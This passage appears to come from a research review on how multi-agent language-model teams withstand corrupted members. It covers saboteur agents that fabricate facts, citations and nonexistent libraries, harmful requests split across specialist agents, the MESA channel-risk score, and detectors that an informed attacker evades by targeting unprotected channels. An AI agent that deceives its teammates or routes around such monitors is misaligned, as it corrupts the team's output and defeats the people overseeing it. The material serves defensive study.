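|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 18.8 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Centralized | 9.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
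| Layered | 12.2 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

The decentralized team lost twice as much as the centralized one when the saboteur invented facts, but about the same when it argued for an inferior solution. Both tactics are attempts to persuade, so persuasiveness alone doesn't explain the difference. A fabricated fact may be especially dangerous among peers because everyone can build on it. In one example, the saboteur recommended a software library that didn't exist, the other agents accepted it, and the program failed.

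The damage also depended on the task. Fabricated facts lowered the decentralized team's score on Python problems from 84 to 55 percent, but its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell only from 85 to 76 percent. The centralized team lost 11 points on the Python problems and 6 on MMLU. Its losses may be smaller partly because the saboteur was chosen at random and usually wasn't the coordinator.

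Some false claims barely spread in any network, though this depends on the model. When the attacker in *NetSafe* defended crude stereotypes instead of false facts, the uncorrupted GPT-4o mini agents still rejected at least 99.8 percent of the stereotypes after ten turns, both in a chain and in a fully connected team. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell from about 96 percent to 69 percent in the chain and 70 percent in the fully connected team.

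### Do the agents hold the same information?

Adding agents helps a team correct a false claim only if those agents have some way of knowing it is false. In *NetSafe*, every agent saw the full question. On mathematics questions, agents could also redo the calculation, and the fully connected team lost least. On factual questions, they could check the attacker's argument only against their memory, and average losses across the five networks were almost four times as large as on mathematics. This supports the explanation, but the two sets of questions also differ in difficulty and format.

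Dense connections should protect a team less when each agent holds different information. If only a corrupted database agent knows a customer's balance, the other agents have no second source to check it against, even if they can talk to each other, so they may repeat the same false figure.

An extra link can still help if it carries an independent copy of the evidence, as in Zhou and colleagues' study of faulty messages. None of these studies varied both the network and how the facts were divided, so this explanation remains largely untested. A simple test would give the same six agents either complete records or one record each, then corrupt one agent in a star network and in a fully connected one.

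### Does a vote or a single agent decide?

In the tests by Chataigner and colleagues, the dense networks changed little with one to three corrupted agents, but they were also the only networks whose agents voted. Voting could explain some of their advantage, because one corrupted agent among five has only one vote.

A vote can't protect a team whose members already believe the false claim, as the decentralized team in *Who's the Mole?* shows. Voting also can't explain the differences between networks in *NetSafe* or in Abedini and colleagues' debates, because none of those teams voted. In the debates, the attack success rate in the fully connected team was between the rates for a corrupted hub and a corrupted leaf.

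The obvious experiment is to keep the network the same and change how the team chooses its final answer. Researchers could let one agent decide in the fully connected team, or have all the agents in the chain vote. If an experiment saved every agent's answer, they could do this without running the models again.

### Persuaded agents or wrong final answers?

A team can still give the right answer after an attacker has persuaded many of its agents. In *NetSafe*'s fully connected team, the five uncorrupted agents were right on 80.4 percent of the factual statements on average after ten turns with one attacker. A majority vote among them would always have been right if no more than two were wrong on any statement, but right only 67 percent of the time if three were wrong whenever any were. For the team connected in a chain, the same calculation gives a range from 74 to 100 percent. The published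 averages therefore don't show which team would have made better decisions.

Lee and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a set of difficult mathematics problems, show that measuring the accuracy of individual agents can hide a team's failure. Under the confidence rule, agents in the sparser network were right 21 percent of the time on average, while those in the fully connected network were never right. But the majority of sound agents was wrong on every problem in both networks, so the sparser team's final answers were no better.

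In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) used a different measure, a safety score from 0 to 90. They gave teams of five GPT-4o agents 5,000 medical requests designed to draw out unsafe advice. One agent at a random position had a manipulative personality and invented citations, fabricated evidence and pretended that experts agreed. A separate model then scored the team against a code of medical ethics, using either the first 100 tokens (short pieces of text) or the whole response.

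| Team | Loss, first 100 tokens | Loss, whole response | What the judge scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2.6% | 2.7% | The whole exchange |
| Layered | 3.2% | 4.5% | The final agent's summary |
| Centralized | 6.0% | 3.6% | The leader's verdict |
| Shared pool | 8.7% | 9.6% | The whole discussion |

The losses are given as shares of the score without the attacker, not in points. The team with a shared pool lost the most, and every agent in it had access to every message, as in a fully connected network. The decentralized team, whose agents messaged each other as equals, lost the least. *MedSentry* therefore supports teams without a leader, but not giving every agent access to every message.

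Some of these comparisons are unfair because the teams were scored differently. When the judge scores a whole discussion, it may be scoring the saboteur's own messages too, whereas a leader can leave those messages out of its verdict. Comparing the decentralized team with the shared pool avoids most of this problem, because the judge scored the full exchange in both.

The ranking also changed with the length of the debate. After three rounds instead of one, the centralized team's loss grew to between 17 and 19 percent, while the decentralized team's stayed at 2 to 3 percent. The shared pool's loss fell from about 13 percent with three agents to about 9 percent with six.

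### When the user is the attacker

*NetSafe* and *MedSentry* both put the attacker inside the team. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), none of the agents are corrupted. Instead, the user asks for something harmful, and the best outcome is a refusal. The study's limitations section excludes adversarial agents inside the system, so its results can't show whether a mesh would limit the damage from a corrupted member.

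The star completed 31 percent of BrowserART's harmful browser tasks, the mesh 7 percent, and a single GPT-4o agent 10 percent. The proposed explanation is that every agent in the mesh saw the whole request and could object to it, while specialists in the star received separate, harmless-looking instructions to click a button or fill in a field. The mesh refused 78 percent of the tasks at the planning stage, and the star refused 45 percent.

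The chain wrote the most harmful programs and refused only 8.1 percent of the harmful programming tasks during planning. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in turn, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The chain also came last on computer tasks, but this is weaker evidence against it, because it completed only three more of the 44 harmful tasks than the star, which completed the fewest.

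A network that refuses harmful tasks can also be less useful for harmless ones. The mesh succeeded at 81 percent of harmless browser tasks, compared with 95 percent for the chain and 98 percent for the star. Giving the mesh's agents a shared memory raised its success to 98 percent and barely changed how many harmful tasks it completed, so having more connections did not have to make the network less useful.

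How much the arrangement matters also depends on the model. Teams using GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful programming tasks. With Qwen3-VL, a weaker model, teams connected in a star completed 37 percent of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 20 to 21 percent for the other two arrangements. A ranking from one experiment is therefore a poor basis for deciding how to connect a team that might contain a saboteur.

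## Can the damage be predicted from the network diagram?

A developer who can't change a team's network can still ask where a false message would do the most harm. Li and colleagues tried to predict this without staging any attacks. Their score, MESA, ranks the team's channels, the one-way links that carry messages from one agent to another.

### Corrupting one channel at a time

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues measured the harm from every channel. They ran a team on a task without interference, then ran it again while a language model rewrote the messages on one channel to be relevant but false. In one example, a rewritten message from the database agent led a customer-service team to approve a request it had correctly denied. The experimenters left the other channels alone, but the agents could pass the false information on.

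The experiments used eight networks: a chain, a one-way ring, a star, a hierarchy, a hybrid, a fully connected network and two random networks of seven agents. The teams ran on up to five small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks were 20 customer-service cases, 50 Python problems, and 75 mathematics and common-sense questions that identical agents debated.

In customer service, corrupting one channel of the chain overturned about 35 percent of the right decisions on average, compared with 10 percent in the fully connected network. In debate, no network's average was above 7 percent. The results probably differ between the tasks because the customer-service agents each held different facts, while every debater saw the whole question. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the facts.

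The harm was also concentrated in certain channels within each network. In customer service, the worst fifth of the channels accounted for 59 percent of the successful attacks. Some of that concentration is luck, because the worst channels were identified after the results were known, and with only 20 cases a few chance failures can move a channel up the list.

### Six features of the diagram and two tests

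Six of the score's eight features come from the network diagram.

| Feature of a channel | What it measures | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | How many of the shortest routes between agents use the channel | Raises it |
| Bottleneck | How long the detour is without the channel | Raises it |
| Bridge | Whether there is no detour at all | Raises it |
| Endpoint connections | How many links the better-connected of its two agents has | Lowers it |
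| Sender's reach | How many channels leave the sender | Lowers it |
| Receiver's sources | How many channels lead to the receiver | Lowers it |

The last three features lower the score because Li and colleagues treat connections as a sign of redundancy. An agent with many sources can compare a false message with what the other sources sent.

The remaining two features come from test runs without an attack. In one test, the researchers remove a channel and measure how much the team's accuracy falls. In the other, they keep the channel and replace its messages with filler that suits the sender's role but contains no information. Both tests need sample tasks with known answers.

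Neither test is equivalent to sending a false message, because an agent may look elsewhere for the facts if a message is blank but may accept a false one without checking. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found a similar problem when measuring the importance of whole agents. The results depended on the method, and asking a judge model to estimate how a team would perform without an agent was a poor substitute for removing it.

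### A worked example

Suppose five customer-service agents form a chain, which has four channels. For each feature, we rank the channels from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), give tied channels their average rank, and reverse the ranks for the three features that lower the score. The bridge feature is either 1 or 0. A channel's score is the average of its eight values.

In a chain, betweenness is the only one of the six diagram features that varies between channels. Four shortest routes use the first channel, six use the second, six the third and four the last, so the betweenness ranks are 0.17, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.17. The other five features add 3 to every channel's total, with 1 coming from the fact that every channel is a bridge and 0.5 from each of the four features on which all channels tie. The test results below are invented.

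| Channel | Extra failures in 10 tasks when removed | Extra failures in 10 tasks when blanked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing agent to database agent | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Database agent to policy agent | 4 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Policy agent to transaction agent | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Transaction agent to supervisor | 3 | 1 | 0.52 |

The database agent's channel ranks highest in both tests, so its score is

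(0.83 + 3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 8 = 0.73.

The two middle channels would tie if scored from the diagram alone. All the channels tie in a one-way ring and, more surprisingly, in a star with links in both directions. In the star, a channel from the hub to a leaf loses points because the hub has many outgoing channels, and a channel from a leaf to the hub loses the same number because the hub has many incoming channels. The other four features are equal for both.

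### How well did the score predict the harm?

Li and colleagues tested the ranking in customer service with three models and five networks, leaving out the fully connected and random ones. They computed the scores on one group of cases and measured the attacks on another, then swapped the groups.

When a developer could monitor 10 percent of the channels, choosing them at random covered 15.5 percent of the successful attacks. Choosing them by the six diagram features covered 16.9 percent, by the full score 33.9 percent, and with perfect hindsight 39.6 percent. When monitoring 20 percent of the channels, random choice covered 22.0 percent of the attacks, the diagram features 24.9 percent, and the full score 42.9 percent.

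A random 10 percent of channels covers more than 10 percent of the attacks because the number of channels is rounded up. In four of the five networks, 10 percent rounds up to one channel, which in the chain is a quarter of the total. In the hybrid, it rounds up to two. The full score was therefore often good at picking out one very harmful channel, while the diagram alone was hardly better than chance.

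Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a second analysis. They fitted a statistical model to attack results from some networks and tested it on a network left out of the fitting. They measured its success across all budgets on a scale where a random order scores about 0.5. The model scored 0.473 with the diagram features, 0.641 with the two tests and 0.630 with all eight features. The unfitted average of all eight scored 0.650, so a developer doesn't need data from past attacks to use that average.

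They also tried adding each channel's closeness to the final decision or action, but this lowered coverage at the 20 percent budget by 4.4 points. In the chains of Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, later corruption usually changed more answers. The difference may be because every agent in those chains had the full profile and could correct an early error. A customer-service agent may lack the facts to do so, and then an early lie can do as much harm as a late one. The result also measures only what closeness adds to the two tests, which may already capture some of its effect.

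The score worked much less well where agents shared information. On the Python problems, where every agent saw the specification, choosing by score covered only 1.2 points more of the attacks than choosing at random, at either budget. In the two random networks, which have many alternative routes, the rank correlation between score and harm averaged 0.19, and it was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

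For customer service, the ranking did carry over to other software. When the researchers rebuilt the teams in LangGraph, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured harm was 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for another.

### Why does a corrupted hub still cost so much?

In the debates of Abedini and colleagues, a corrupted hub did far more damage than a corrupted leaf, and the eigenvector rule of Xie and colleagues also picks the hub as the worst starting point. *MAS-Shield* (2025), which chooses agents to audit, likewise gives an agent a higher score for having more connections. MESA, however, lowers a channel's score if it links to a well-connected agent.

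The two approaches are compatible, because corrupting a channel is different from corrupting an agent. In a star with four leaves, rewriting one of the hub's channels misleads one leaf. The other three still get the true message, and the hub still makes an honest decision. A corrupted leaf can lie on only one channel, but a corrupted hub can lie on all four and choose the final answer, so having several channels no longer limits the damage.

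Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether a hub's number of channels explains its effect when they corrupted several customer-service channels at once. Attacks on two random channels succeeded 35 percent of the time, on three 39 percent and on five 50 percent. Attacks on the two highest-ranked channels succeeded 48 percent of the time, and on the two lowest-ranked about 26 percent. The success rate grew more slowly than the number of channels, which suggests that the number can't fully explain a hub's effect. But the researchers didn't choose channels that all left the same agent. A direct test would corrupt each of a hub's channels separately, then all of them together, and then the hub's decision as well.

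Better evidence comes from much larger groups. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents playing a game in which two agents each pick one of two words and both score if the words match. They took the agents' choice probabilities from four models, including GPT-4o. They started with a population that agreed on one word, made some agents always use the other, and found how many of these agents it took to convert everyone else in at least half the runs.

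The first column of figures gives their medians for a network with a few very well-connected agents. The second is calculated from the numbers of links they report.

| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Share of all link ends they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | About 16% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | About 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | About 16% |

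For example, the best-connected 2.5 percent of the agents have 54.8 links on average, compared with 8.64 for the whole population, so they hold

0.025 × 54.8 ÷ 8.64 = 16 percent

of the link ends. An agent in this game takes part in conversations in proportion to its links. The attackers therefore seem to need about the same share of the conversations wherever they sit, and hubs are efficient because each one takes part in so many. This is a pattern in the medians, and individual models and word pairs varied widely. The game also has no right answer for agents to defend, so it says little about how well a small team with evidence would resist.

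### Faulty agents at the centre or the edge

Zheng and colleagues compared central and outer positions in small teams, but their faulty agents were weaker models, not saboteurs. In their seven-agent star network, accuracy rose much more when the one sound agent was at the center than when it was on the outside.

They repeated the comparison with agents that stated their confidence and could adopt a more confident neighbour's answer. The table shows average accuracy before and after the exchange.

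| Questions | Agents | Faulty hub, one sound leaf | Sound hub, faulty leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | 67% to 69% | 61% to 100% |
| Safety | 7 | 17% to 4% | 21% to 43% |
| Common sense | 7 | 41% to 49% | 37% to 77% |
| Mathematics | 15 | 61% to 69% | 68% to 99% |
| Safety | 15 | 24% to 24% | 23% to 62% |

The sound hub did better in every row, though each row covers only ten questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that teams stay robust when faulty agents hold critical positions. This doesn't fit their first test on safety questions, in which the team's joint answer was right on one question in ten with a faulty hub and nine in ten with a sound one. They also describe placing faulty agents at the most and least connected points of random networks, but give separate figures only for the star.

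Six of the seven agents were faulty in both arrangements, so the comparison tests where to put the one good agent. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on coordination tasks. Putting the strong agents in the best-connected positions instead of the outer ones raised the score by 1.5 with 8 agents and by 10.6 with 50. In a network whose hubs had only slightly more links than other agents, the same placement raised the score by 2.2 with 16 agents but lowered it by 2.9 with 32, although that reversal may be noise.

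### What the diagram leaves out

*ValueFlow* (2026) describes another attempt to predict influence from a diagram. The experiment altered the values one agent expressed and measured how far the team's outputs shifted. A simple formula predicted the shift from the share of output agents the altered agent could reach, the number of agents it heard, and how strongly a single agent responds to its peers, but it left about 88 percent of the variation unexplained.

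One reason is that agents respond differently depending on how many others they hear from and what the message is about. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, had 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B decide whether to share a political post. An agent with 10 contacts, 2 of whom had shared the post, shared it at most 1 percent of the time. An agent with 100 contacts, 20 of whom had shared it (the same proportion), shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

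After measuring these responses for each post and number of contacts, Baumann and Starnini could predict fairly accurately how far a post would spread through a network. This accuracy was partly guaranteed, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. A team that exchanges long arguments would be harder to measure. Still, as with the clean-run tests, a diagram is much more useful once someone has observed how the agents behave in it.

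### Does it help to check only the riskiest channels?

Li and colleagues tested whether their ranking could guide a defence in customer service. A detector compared each message on the chosen channels with the receiver's evidence from other sources. If it flagged a message, the software replaced it with a neutral placeholder and the team continued.

| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
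|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| Top-ranked 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Checking the top-ranked fifth of channels prevented nearly as many attacks as checking all of them, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. The estimates are imprecise because the test covered only ten combinations of model and network. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 21 to 44 percent for the top-ranked channels and 0 to 29 percent for randomly chosen ones.

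Even when the detector checked every channel, it failed to stop about two thirds of the attacks, so the detector itself was a bigger limitation than its placement. This may be because the most harmful lies concern facts that the receiver can't get from anyone else, which leaves the detector with nothing to compare them to.

A fixed ranking is also risky if the attacker knows it. In another test, the developer protected the two top-ranked channels and the attacker corrupted three. When the attacker chose the top three, 7 to 20 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the network. When it knew which two were protected and chose the next three, 97 percent succeeded in the worst case. In tests on the chain, ring and star, protecting two channels drawn at random from the top four lowered the informed attacker's success rate from 58.3 to 47.8 percent, but the success rate of the attacker that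 chose the top three rose from 9.2 to 12.8 percent.

The most harmful channels may also be the hardest to reach. In the ring, corrupting messages from internal agents such as the supervisor overturned about 70 percent of the right decisions. Corrupting messages that an outsider could influence more easily, through the customer-facing agent or the database, overturned 5 to 18 percent. When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to channels it could realistically reach, protecting the top-ranked one cut the attack success rate in the star from 16.3 to 10.4 percent. In the chain, ring, hybrid and fully connected networks, where at most 5 percent of these attacks succeeded without this protection, it lowered the rate by no more than about two percentage points.
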